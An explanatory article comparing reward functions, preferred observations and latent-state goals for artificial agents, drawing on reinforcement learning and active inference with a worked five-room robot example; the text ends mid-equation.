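# Reward functions, preferred observations and latent-state goals: three ways to specify what an agent wants

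## States, observations and models: what an agent can be given a goal about

An artificial agent is a machine or program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its designer has to specify its goal in a form its software can use. The goal can be to accumulate a numerical score, as a game-playing program accumulates points. It can also be to bring about a particular sensor reading, or a condition of the world as the agent's internal model represents it. In simple cases all three lead to the same behaviour, but they can lead to different behaviour when a sensor misleads or the model is wrong.

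Most of the mathematics comes from two research traditions, reinforcement learning and active inference. Reinforcement learning, by the textbook definition used in *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019), means learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. Active inference, a framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston did most to develop, treats both perception and action as probabilistic inference. Instead of a reward, it uses a preference distribution, which is fixed and gives high probability to the observations or states the agent should seek. Both traditions describe the agent's situation with the same formal object.

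### Markov decision processes, with and without full observation

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent and a world that interact in discrete time steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, specify such a process by four components:

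- a set of states, S;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function, R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The "Markov" in Markov decision process (MDP) refers to the assumption that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states would not improve the prediction. A state therefore has to contain everything about the present that bears on the future. An MDP also assumes that the agent always knows its current state, even if the effects of its actions are uncertain.

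Few robots meet that second assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues motivate their paper with a robot in an office building that sometimes stays put when it tries to move, and whose sensors sometimes misidentify a corridor as a corner. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) covers such cases by adding a set of observations and a rule for how states produce them. An observation is the set of readings from the agent's sensors at one time step. The state is now latent, meaning that the agent can only infer it. In the version that active inference researchers generally use, the observation depends only on the current state, through a probability P(o | s). Kaelbling and colleagues let it depend on the last action as well.

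The two traditions differ in whether the goal belongs to the problem or to the agent. A standard POMDP includes the reward function in the description of the problem. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) leaves the reward out and defines the process by its states, observations, actions, transition and observation rules and final time step. The formal definition of an agent in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) includes the goal as a preferred distribution over either states or observations, alongside the agent's decision rule and its model of the world. Sajid and colleagues emphasise this difference because it makes what counts as rewarding a property of the agent instead of its environment. The difference matters less for an engineered agent, because a person may well write both the problem description and the agent, but it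 still changes what a goal can refer to.

### Beliefs and policies

An agent that cannot observe the state needs a summary of what it has seen. In a POMDP, that summary is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. The term does not imply conscious conviction. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces the usage to neuroscientists interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief, which is why "belief" and "probability distribution" have become interchangeable in the active inference literature.

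Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent should track a probability distribution over states, rather than only the most probable state, because it needs to take account of how uncertain it is. A lost robot, for example, may do better to look for a landmark than to set off in the direction that is probably right. A correctly computed distribution preserves everything in the history of actions and observations that is relevant to the current state.

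Bayes' rule gives the update. Write Q(s) for the belief before acting. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

Q′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s) ÷ P(o | a),

where the sum runs over all states the agent might have been in. The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition function, and the factor P(o | s′) then raises the probability of states that would explain the new observation. The divisor only makes the probabilities add up to one.

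Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. Moves east or west succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the opposite way, and walls at both ends keep the agent in the corridor. The agent starts out considering squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about its position from two observations that look uninformative, because it knows the likely effect of each move.

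A policy is a rule for choosing actions, but its exact meaning varies. In reinforcement learning it is usually a mapping from states to actions or, under partial observation, from beliefs to actions. For the corridor, such a rule might send the agent west once it is confident enough of being in square 4. In active inference a policy is often a sequence of actions, such as "east, east". Sajid and colleagues note that the two kinds coincide when the sequence is one action long. With a longer sequence, the agent cannot respond to a slip along the way, as it could with a mapping. In practice the difference is smaller, because an active inference agent commonly searches its possible sequences again at every time step and carries out only the next action.

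Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, use "policy" in yet another sense. They divide the latent state into factors, such as the positions of a ball and a paddle, and give each factor one or more "paths", which are alternative sets of transition probabilities. A policy is a combination of paths, one for each factor. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) keep this usage in the glossary of *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, but only for paths that the agent can control. A simple maze has only one factor, so choosing a path means choosing a direction to move in.

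### Generative models and the distance between distributions

To update a belief, an agent needs some version of the transition and observation probabilities. A generative model is the agent's probabilistic account of how latent states change and how they produce observations. For a single moment it is a joint distribution, P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s): how probable each state is, times how probable each observation would be in that state. Over T time steps and a given sequence of actions π it becomes

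P(o₁…o_T, s₁…s_T | π) = P(s₁) × ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, π) × ∏ P(oₜ | sₜ),

where the first product runs from step 2 to step T and the second from step 1. The model is "generative" because the agent can run it forwards and produce predictions: the likely next state after an action, and the likely observation there. Researchers in machine learning often speak more loosely of a world model, which covers any learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, including neural networks with no explicit probabilities.

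The active inference literature separates the generative model, which belongs to the agent, from the generative process, which is the world that produces the observations. Torresan and colleagues give the two the same mathematical structure, and their agent learns to approximate the real transition probabilities from experience. But Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, stress that in general an agent's internal states need not correspond one to one with the states of its environment, because those internal states serve to explain observations and support action. A designer who attaches a goal to a latent state therefore attaches it to part of the model, and the goal concerns the intended part of the world only to the extent that the latent state represents it.

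Active inference also needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, for example how far the observations an agent expects are from the ones it prefers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σₓ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) ).

The KL divergence, KL[Q ‖ P], is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. Kenny explains that it is never negative, is zero only when the distributions are identical, and is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose Q gives a light equal chances of being on or off, while P gives "on" a probability of 0.95. Then KL[Q ‖ P] is about 0.83 and KL[P ‖ Q] is about 0.49. If P gave "off" a probability of zero, KL[Q ‖ P] would be infinite, because "off" would still have a positive probability under Q. A zero in a preference distribution therefore prohibits an outcome absolutely,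 and designers who want a milder preference have to use a small probability instead.

The divergence appears on both sides of active inference. In perception, the exact belief is often too costly to compute, and the agent settles for an approximation Q(s) that minimises the variational free energy,

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o).

The second term does not depend on Q, so lowering F brings the approximate belief closer to the exact one. To choose actions, the agent minimises a related quantity, expected free energy, which is lower for actions expected to satisfy its preferences and reduce its uncertainty.

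### A robot looking for its dock

A robot in a row of five rooms can illustrate the alternatives. It starts in room 2, and its charging dock is in room 5. At each time step it can stay or move one room left or right. Moves always succeed, except that a move into the wall at either end leaves the robot where it is. Its only sensor reports whether a charging light is on, but a bright lamp in room 1 always sets the sensor off.

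| Room | What is there | Probability that the sensor reads "charging light on" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright lamp | 1 |
| 2 | Starting position | 0.05 |
| 3 and 4 | Nothing | 0.05 |
| 5 | Charging dock | 0.95 |

The state is the room the robot is in, and the observation is "on" or "off". The moves are deterministic, so a robot with a correct model that includes its starting room always knows which room it is in, and sensor readings add no information. If the robot is instead switched on in an unknown room and considers all five rooms equally likely, a single "on" reading changes its probabilities to about 0.48 for room 1, 0.45 for room 5 and 0.02 for each room in between. The reading nearly rules out the middle rooms but makes the lamp's room slightly more likely than the dock's.

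Moving right would help the robot work out whether it was in room 1 or at the dock. From room 1, the move leads to room 2, where the sensor almost always reads "off". At the dock, the wall keeps the robot in place, and the sensor most likely reads "on" again. The same action can both change the robot's position and provide evidence about where it was. POMDPs make no formal distinction between acting on the world and gathering information about it, a feature that Kaelbling and colleagues single out as important.

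The designer's wish is that the robot should get to its dock, and there are three ways to write it down.

- **As a reward function:** the robot earns a reward of 1 for each time step in room 5 and 0 for each time step anywhere else, and it acts to maximise the expected total.
- **As a preferred observation:** the robot has a preference distribution that makes "charging light on" much more probable than "off", and it acts so that its expected readings fit.
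- **As an intended state:** the designer marks room 5 in the robot's model as the endpoint, and the robot chooses actions that keep that endpoint within reach.

Because of the lamp, the agent can detect light without being at the dock. Room 1 meets a goal about the light sensor's reading at least as well as room 5 does, and it is one step from the starting position, while the dock is three steps away.

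### The origin of the three-way contrast

The contrast between these specifications comes from the closing discussion of *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, which Friston and colleagues released in December 2023. A journal version, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, appeared in 2025. The paper starts from an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish appeared to learn to play Pong, and it classifies behaviour by how an agent selects its actions. It uses "sentient" in a deliberately narrow sense, to mean planning under preferences about observable outcomes. "Intentional" behaviour adds an endpoint among the latent states.

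In the discussion, they compare this last idea with earlier approaches. In reinforcement learning, whether or not the agent has a model of its world, goals are "defined via a reward function". In similar approaches, which they say include active inference, the agent receives rewards as "privileged (usually precise but sparse) observations". A reward is then a sensor reading that the designer has chosen for the agent to seek. "Sparse" means that it seldom arrives, and "precise" presumably means that it leaves little doubt when it does. They argue that defining preferences directly in the state space brings about "a different kind of behaviour", which combines long-range goals with the efficiency of short-range planning.

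This contrast defines preferred observations more narrowly than active inference requires. As Sajid and colleagues emphasise, an agent can prefer any observation. The robot, for example, can prefer to see its charging light even though no reward is attached to that reading. It is therefore useful to distinguish reward observations from preferred observations in general.

Goals in state space predate 2023. Mazzaglia and colleagues had already sorted the options into preferences over observations, preferences over internal states, rewards recast as preferences, and preferences that the agent learns. They noted that using preferences over internal states assumes that the preferred states and the model are available in advance, unless the agent infers those states from preferred observations. Friston and colleagues added a goal that specifies only the final state, not the route to it, and inductive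 planning, which works backwards from that state to rule out actions that lead away from it. Their proposal changes both where the goal is specified and how the agent plans, so either could be responsible for a difference in behaviour. Little earlier work helps separate their effects. As late as December 2025, Torresan and colleagues wrote that how to specify an active inference agent's preferences had received hardly any attention.

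## Reward functions in model-free and model-based reinforcement learning

A reward function scores one step at a time, so an agent also needs a way to work out which action now will lead to reward later. A model-free agent relies on what it has learned from past attempts, while a model-based agent uses a model to predict what would happen. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore learn at different speeds and respond very differently when the designer changes the goal.

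### Return and the Bellman equation

The quantity that a reinforcement learning agent maximises is the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects from now on, usually with a discount for delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's contribution by a tenth. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, explain that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and is unnecessary when the number of steps is fixed. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, treats 1/(1 − γ) as a rough planning horizon, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9.

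A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. The second kind is an action value, written Q(s, a), and has nothing to do with the beliefs that active inference also writes as Q. For an agent that acts as well as possible, action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′), where V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s, a).

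The sum runs over possible next states s′. The equation breaks a long problem into short ones by defining the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest value in its current state.

To simplify the arithmetic, the robot now earns a reward of 1 for entering room 5, where it docks and the episode ends, and 0 for every other move. With γ = 0.9, moving right from room 4 is worth 1, from room 3 it is worth 0.9, and from room 2 it is worth 0.81. The discount favours the direct route, since without it a robot that wandered for an hour before docking would earn the same return as one that went straight there. A reward of 1 for every time step in the dock, as in the original version, would multiply all these values by ten and leave the best policy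 unchanged.

Nothing in these equations requires the agent to observe the state. When it cannot, it averages the reward over its belief b:

Q\*(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V\*(b′),

where b′ is the belief after the next observation o. Under the original reward, a robot switched on in an unknown room would score its position at only about 0.45 after an "on" reading, because that is the probability it gives to being at the dock. A reward function in a POMDP is thus already a goal about latent states, and the lamp in room 1 has no attraction for an agent that knows the reward function and has a correct model.

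### Q-learning in the row of rooms

A model-free agent learns values or a policy from experience, without learning to predict the next state. Q-learning is the standard example. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action and, in the version that *Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, fills it with zeros at the start. After each move it changes one entry:

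Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracket contains the difference between two estimates of the same value. One is the old entry, and the newer one combines the reward just received with the best entry for the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the newer estimate.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the robot goes straight from room 2 to room 5. The first two moves change no entries, because they earn no reward and lead to rooms whose entries are still zero. The last move earns 1, so the entry for moving right from room 4 rises to 0.5. When the robot repeats the trip, the entry for moving right from room 3 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because room 4 now has a positive entry. The entry for room 4 then rises to 0.75. Room 2 gets its first positive entry on the third trip.

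| Value of moving right from | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 direct trip | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 direct trips | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 direct trips | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 10 direct trips | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Final values | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward spreads back by one room per trip. The table leaves out the hardest part of the problem, reaching the dock for the first time. While every entry is zero, the robot has no reason to prefer one direction. Q-learning agents usually take some actions at random, both at the start and later, in case an untried action is better.

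### Learned models and reward predictors

A model-based agent predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. If the robot has the correct transition probabilities and reward function, it can compute all the final values in the table before it moves. It starts with room 4, where moving right earns 1, then uses room 4's value to compute room 3's, and room 3's to compute room 2's.

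This is a form of backward induction, which Da Costa and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess. They prove that, for a task with a fixed number of steps, the method finds every policy that maximises expected reward. They informally describe it as planning backwards from a goal state. Working backwards is therefore a standard technique for maximising reward, and it does not require a separately designated endpoint.

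Most agents have to learn their models. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns to play games without being given the rules. It learns three functions. The first converts past observations, such as images of the screen, into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the next latent state and the immediate reward. The third takes a latent state and predicts its value and which actions are promising.

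To choose a move, MuZero simulates many possible futures inside this model, 800 of them per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It scores a simulated future of k steps by adding up the predicted rewards and the predicted value of the state at the end:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ v(sₖ).

The final term matters whenever the reward lies beyond the end of the simulation. If a robot in room 2 simulates only two moves, it doesn't reach the dock in the simulation, so it predicts zero reward for every sequence of moves. If it has also learned that room 4 is worth 1, then "right, right" scores 0.81, higher than any other sequence.

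MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also outscored the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. To isolate the method's contribution, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search. They tested this model-free version only on Ms. Pac-Man, where it learned much more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. They suspect that search provides better training targets than Q-learning does, which would make the model useful during learning as well as when choosing a move.

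Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also predicts reward from a latent state. However, it uses its simulated futures to train a policy, then acts on that policy without searching.

In both systems, the reward predictor reads the latent state, so a sharp division between "goals in a reward function" and "goals in latent space" does not fit some of the best-known model-based agents. The two approaches differ in who decides which latent states are good. MuZero's designers supply rewards, and training determines which latent states predict them. The designers do not choose a target latent state, and would find it hard to do so. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the latent state to match the true state of the environment, or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. It only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy.

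### What happens when the goal changes

Suppose the robot has learned the final values in the table, and the designer now wants it to go to room 1. Entering room 1 now earns 1 and ends the episode, while entering room 5 earns nothing. The robot starts in room 2, next to its new goal. Its table still gives 0.81 for moving right and 0.656 for moving left, so it moves right.

The first move does not correct the mistake. The robot gets no reward on entering room 3, as it expected, and the entry for room 3 is still 0.9, so the update leaves room 2's entry at 0.81. The table changes only when the robot moves from room 4 to room 5 and gets less reward than expected, which reduces room 4's entry from 1 to 0.5. That correction then has to spread back through the table over further trips, as the original reward did. Random exploration can speed this up. A single step left from room 2 would raise the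 entry for that action to 0.828, just enough to change the robot's choice there. But each room's entry has to be corrected separately, and a realistic task has far more than five states.

A robot that plans with a model can keep its transition probabilities and replace the reward function. After it recomputes the values, moving left is worth 1 from room 2, 0.9 from room 3 and 0.81 from room 4, so the robot moves left on its first attempt.

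This advantage depends on what the agent has learned besides the transitions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that MuZero's search uses a learned value function to evaluate the ends of simulated futures and a learned policy to decide which actions to simulate, and both reflect the old goal. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, when the learned policy alone chose the action. An agent that depends so heavily on its learned policy could not simply switch to a new reward function. Dreamer would also have to retrain its policy, although it could do so on simulated experience.

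MuZero's latent state may also make it harder to give the agent a new goal. MuZero learns to represent only what helps to predict reward, value and policy, so it may discard details that did not matter for the old goal. If the colour of a door never affected the score, the latent state may not record it, and then no new reward function on that state could send the agent to the red door.

Learning the model without any reward avoids this dependence. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict the immediate result of an action and another to estimate how likely one observation is to lead to another within a given number of steps. Their maze experiments used data from random wandering, without a goal or reward labels. Given a goal observation, the agent chose the action whose predicted result made the goal more likely. Both models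 stayed fixed when the goal changed.

Kong and colleagues compare this to a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, in which rats explored a maze for ten days with no food at the end. Once food appeared, those rats soon took nearly as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the beginning. They had evidently learned the layout before the food appeared. Model-free methods can also gain some of this flexibility if the agent receives the goal as an extra input and learns values for many goals at once, as in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

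### Sparse rewards and shaping

The robot's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero except when the robot reaches the dock. This hardly matters with five rooms, because a robot that chooses left or right at random takes an average of 18 moves to get from room 2 to room 5. In a row of 50 rooms with the dock at the far end, the average would be 2,448 moves, and the robot would learn nothing about the reward until it reached the dock. A planner can avoid this wait only if its model already covers the route to the goal.

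A dense reward gives the agent feedback throughout a task. In 2016, Gautam Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. Rewarding the glider at the end of each flight for the altitude it had gained did not work. It learned best when they rewarded it at each time step, based on the vertical speed and acceleration of the surrounding air.

But extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the designer tries to help the robot by giving it a reward of 0.5 each time it enters room 4. From room 4, moving right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving back and forth between rooms 3 and 4 forever gives 0.5 every second step, for a discounted total of about 2.37. The best policy is now to do this and never dock. Any bonus above about 0.21 has the same effect.

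Potential-based shaping adds guidance without creating such loops. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives its normal reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

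Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. (In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.) The agent cannot affect −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the optimal policy stays the same.

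The extra reward must have exactly this form, with the same discount factor as the task and a potential of zero wherever an episode ends. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved the result in 1999, also showed that any other form of extra reward changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

The robot's designer could set the potentials of rooms 1 to 4 to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the dock's to 0. Moving right from rooms 2, 3 and 4 then gives rewards of 0.2, 0.175 and 0.25, so each step towards the dock brings an immediate reward. Going back from room 4 to room 3 gives a reward of −0.3, and the robot recovers only 0.175 by returning. The direct route has a discounted return of 0.56, which is the original 0.81 minus the starting potential of 0.25.

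Shaping preserves the optimal policy, so it does not help if the original reward poorly described what the designer wanted. It also does not guarantee fast learning. For example, potentials that rise towards the lamp instead of the dock would leave the optimal policy unchanged but make it harder to find.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

Friston and colleagues classify model-free reinforcement learning, like reflexes and thermostats, as "reactive", meaning that the agent acts without anticipating the consequences of its actions. The description fits their main example, Q-learning with a lookup table. The trained robot in room 2 compares three numbers, for left, stay and right. Those numbers depend on what happened in later rooms during training, but the robot doesn't represent those rooms when it chooses an action.

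They also count agents that replace the table with a neural network as model-free. The label is less certain for these agents, because a network can carry out many steps of computation between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses those steps to plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated planning in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their version has four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make a level impossible to solve. The agent was a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Recurrent networks carry information forward in an internal memory, and this one arranged its memory in a grid the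 same size as the board. It had three layers and performed three rounds of computation before each move. It trained on 250 million moves and had no component dedicated to predicting the next state.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first looked for plans in the network's memory by training linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on its activity at each square of the board. The probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way. They did far better than similar probes trained only on the board. With 160 adjustable numbers each, they were too simple to compute the solutions themselves, so the information was already in the network.

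Probes read after each round of computation showed routes forming, often several at a time, with some growing forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These selected examples are weak evidence on their own for a particular search method. A more systematic test held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation. The routes decoded from its memory predicted its later moves better as the rounds went on.

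A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues next changed the plan and watched the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent itself or for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then altered its memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes. Each figure below is an average over five sets of probes, tested on 200 levels.

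| Layer altered | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: untrained probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with untrained probes varied widely between sets, but the gap is large, especially in the third layer, and is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes it represents. The timing during training is further evidence. Over the first 50 million moves, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra computing time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

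The setting was favourable for finding planning, because planning helps in Sokoban and the network's grid-shaped memory made it easy to know where to look. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

One clear case is enough to show that a model-free agent need not be reactive. "Model-free" describes how designers build and train an agent, while "reactive" describes how it chooses actions. The Sokoban agent could also search backwards from a target without having a latent state designated as its endpoint. The targets were visible on the board, and training on reward was enough for the agent to start plans from them.

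## Preferred observations and states in active inference

An active inference agent evaluates each plan by comparing the future it predicts with the future it prefers, instead of adding up rewards. It also counts what it would learn along the way in the plan's favour. The idea comes from biology, where an organism has to keep its sensations within a range it can survive. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a preference as a kind of built-in optimism. The agent treats preferred sensations as more likely than others, and so favours the actions that would produce them.

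Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the literature often writes P(o) both for the observations a model predicts and for the ones the agent prefers. This has caused some confusion. Torresan and colleagues distinguish the two by writing P\* for the preference distribution.

### Inferring the state

Before it can plan, the agent has to estimate what state it is in. It does so by lowering the variational free energy, which can also take the form

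F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)],

where E is an average over the belief Q(s). The first term, the complexity, measures how far the new belief has moved from the belief before the observation. The average that follows the minus sign is the accuracy, which measures how well the new belief explains the observation. The agent therefore changes its mind only as far as the evidence justifies.

Suppose the robot knows that it is either in room 4 or at the dock in room 5, with equal probability, and its sensor then reads "on".

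| New probability of being at the dock | Complexity | Accuracy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | −1.524 | 1.524 |
| 0.95 | 0.495 | −0.199 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.693 | −0.051 | 0.744 |

A robot that ignores the reading explains it badly, and one that becomes certain changes its belief more than a fallible sensor justifies. F is lowest at 0.95, the same answer Bayes' rule gives. Bayes' rule is quicker with two rooms, but in larger problems the agent can lower F in small steps. The agents in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* do this for past, present and future states, separately for each plan they consider.

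The preference distribution does not appear in this calculation, so a robot does not come to believe it is at the dock just because it wants to see its charging light.

### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy needs an observation, and the future has not supplied any yet. The agent therefore averages over the observations that it predicts. For one future time step, let Q(s) and Q(o) be the states and observations it predicts under a given plan. In its most common form, the expected free energy is

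G = −E[ln P\*(o)] − E[ KL[Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s)] ].

The average E[ln P\*(o)] is the pragmatic value of the plan, which is high when the agent expects observations that it prefers. The other average is the epistemic value, or expected information gain, which measures how much the next observation is likely to change the agent's belief about the state. Both terms enter G with a minus sign, so a lower G is better, and the agent favors plans that it expects to bring preferred observations and information about the state.

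The same quantity can be split differently:

G = KL[Q(o) ‖ P\*(o)] + E[ H[P(o | s)] ].

The first term is the risk, the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about the sensor reading that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The agent therefore favours places where its readings are dependable. H stands for entropy, −Σ P ln P, which is zero when an outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The two forms agree because the risk equals −E[ln P\*(o)] minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and the ambiguity equals that entropy minus the information gain, so the entropy cancels in the sum.

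Let the robot prefer "on" with probability 0.9 and "off" with probability 0.1, and suppose it knows where each move leads. At the dock it expects "on" with probability 0.95:

- risk = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.017
- ambiguity = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199
- expected free energy ≈ 0.215

In rooms 2 to 4, the agent expects "on" with probability 0.05. The ambiguity is still 0.199, because the sensor is wrong just as often, but the risk rises to 1.994 and the total to about 2.19. The dock is far better than any of these rooms, but the lamp in room 1 creates a problem for this preference.

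Information gain is zero in that calculation because the robot already knows its position. It matters when the robot could be in room 4 or room 5 and has not yet taken a reading.

| Next action | −E[ln P\*(o)] | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0.215 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Stay | 1.204 | 0.495 | 0.709 |
| Move left | 2.193 | 0 | 2.193 |

Staying is the only informative choice, because the robot would then be in one of two rooms with different readings. But moving right puts it at the dock in either case, so it does not need to find out where it started. If the designer removed the preference by giving "on" and "off" a probability of 0.5 each, all three actions would have the same pragmatic value. Staying would then have the lowest score, so the robot would stay and take a reading just to locate itself.

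When an agent is still learning its model, the objective usually includes a third term, novelty, which rewards observations that would teach the agent about the transition or observation probabilities. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) shows how the terms relate to older methods. Without the information-seeking terms, the agent does KL control, which only steers the predicted states towards a target distribution. Without the risk term, it does Bayesian experimental design, which chooses actions only for what they reveal.

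### From scores to actions

The agent adds up G over the time steps of each plan and converts the totals into probabilities:

Q(π) = exp(−G(π)) ÷ Σ exp(−G(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the plans. This is a softmax function, which gives plans with lower scores higher probabilities.

If the designer closes the door between rooms 1 and 2, moving left from room 2 leaves the robot where it is. The robot starts in room 2 and considers all 27 plans of three moves. "Right, right, right" is the best plan, with a score of 2.193 + 2.193 + 0.215 = 4.60. Each of the other 26 plans keeps the robot in ordinary rooms and scores 6.58. The best plan is about seven times as probable as any other, but its probability is only 22% because there are 26 alternatives.

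The robot can still choose well if it adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with each action, a rule called Bayesian model averaging. Moving right gets 46%, and staying and moving left get 27% each. Some agents also multiply G by a precision parameter before applying the softmax. With a precision of 4, the best plan alone would have a probability of 99%.

If the robot planned only two moves ahead, it would have no basis for choosing, just like a reward-maximising robot that plans two moves ahead without a learned value function.

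The standard method also scores only fixed sequences of actions, which *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) identifies as a limitation when outcomes are uncertain. For a plan to look first and then decide, the score includes the value of the information, through the epistemic term, but not the benefit of the better decision that the information would allow.

### Competing definitions

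Unlike variational free energy, expected free energy has no agreed definition from which its various forms follow. Champion and colleagues identify four formulations, two with preferences over observations and two with preferences over states, and ask whether one of them could serve as that definition.

A deeper disagreement is about where the epistemic term comes from. Proponents often present information-seeking as an advantage of active inference over reinforcement learning, because it is supposed to follow from minimising free energy into the future, whereas reinforcement learning designers tend to add exploration bonuses by hand. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). They extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, and get a quantity that discourages exploration. Expected free energy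 is that quantity minus the expected information gain, so on their account the drive to explore comes from the subtraction, not from free energy itself.

Kenny reaches a compatible result by a different route. The usual derivation of expected free energy relies on two approximations, one of which treats the agent's belief after a future observation as equal to its belief before it. Taken literally, that would mean the agent learns nothing from observations, so the information gain would be zero. Without either approximation, Kenny obtains

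G = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] + H[Q(o)],

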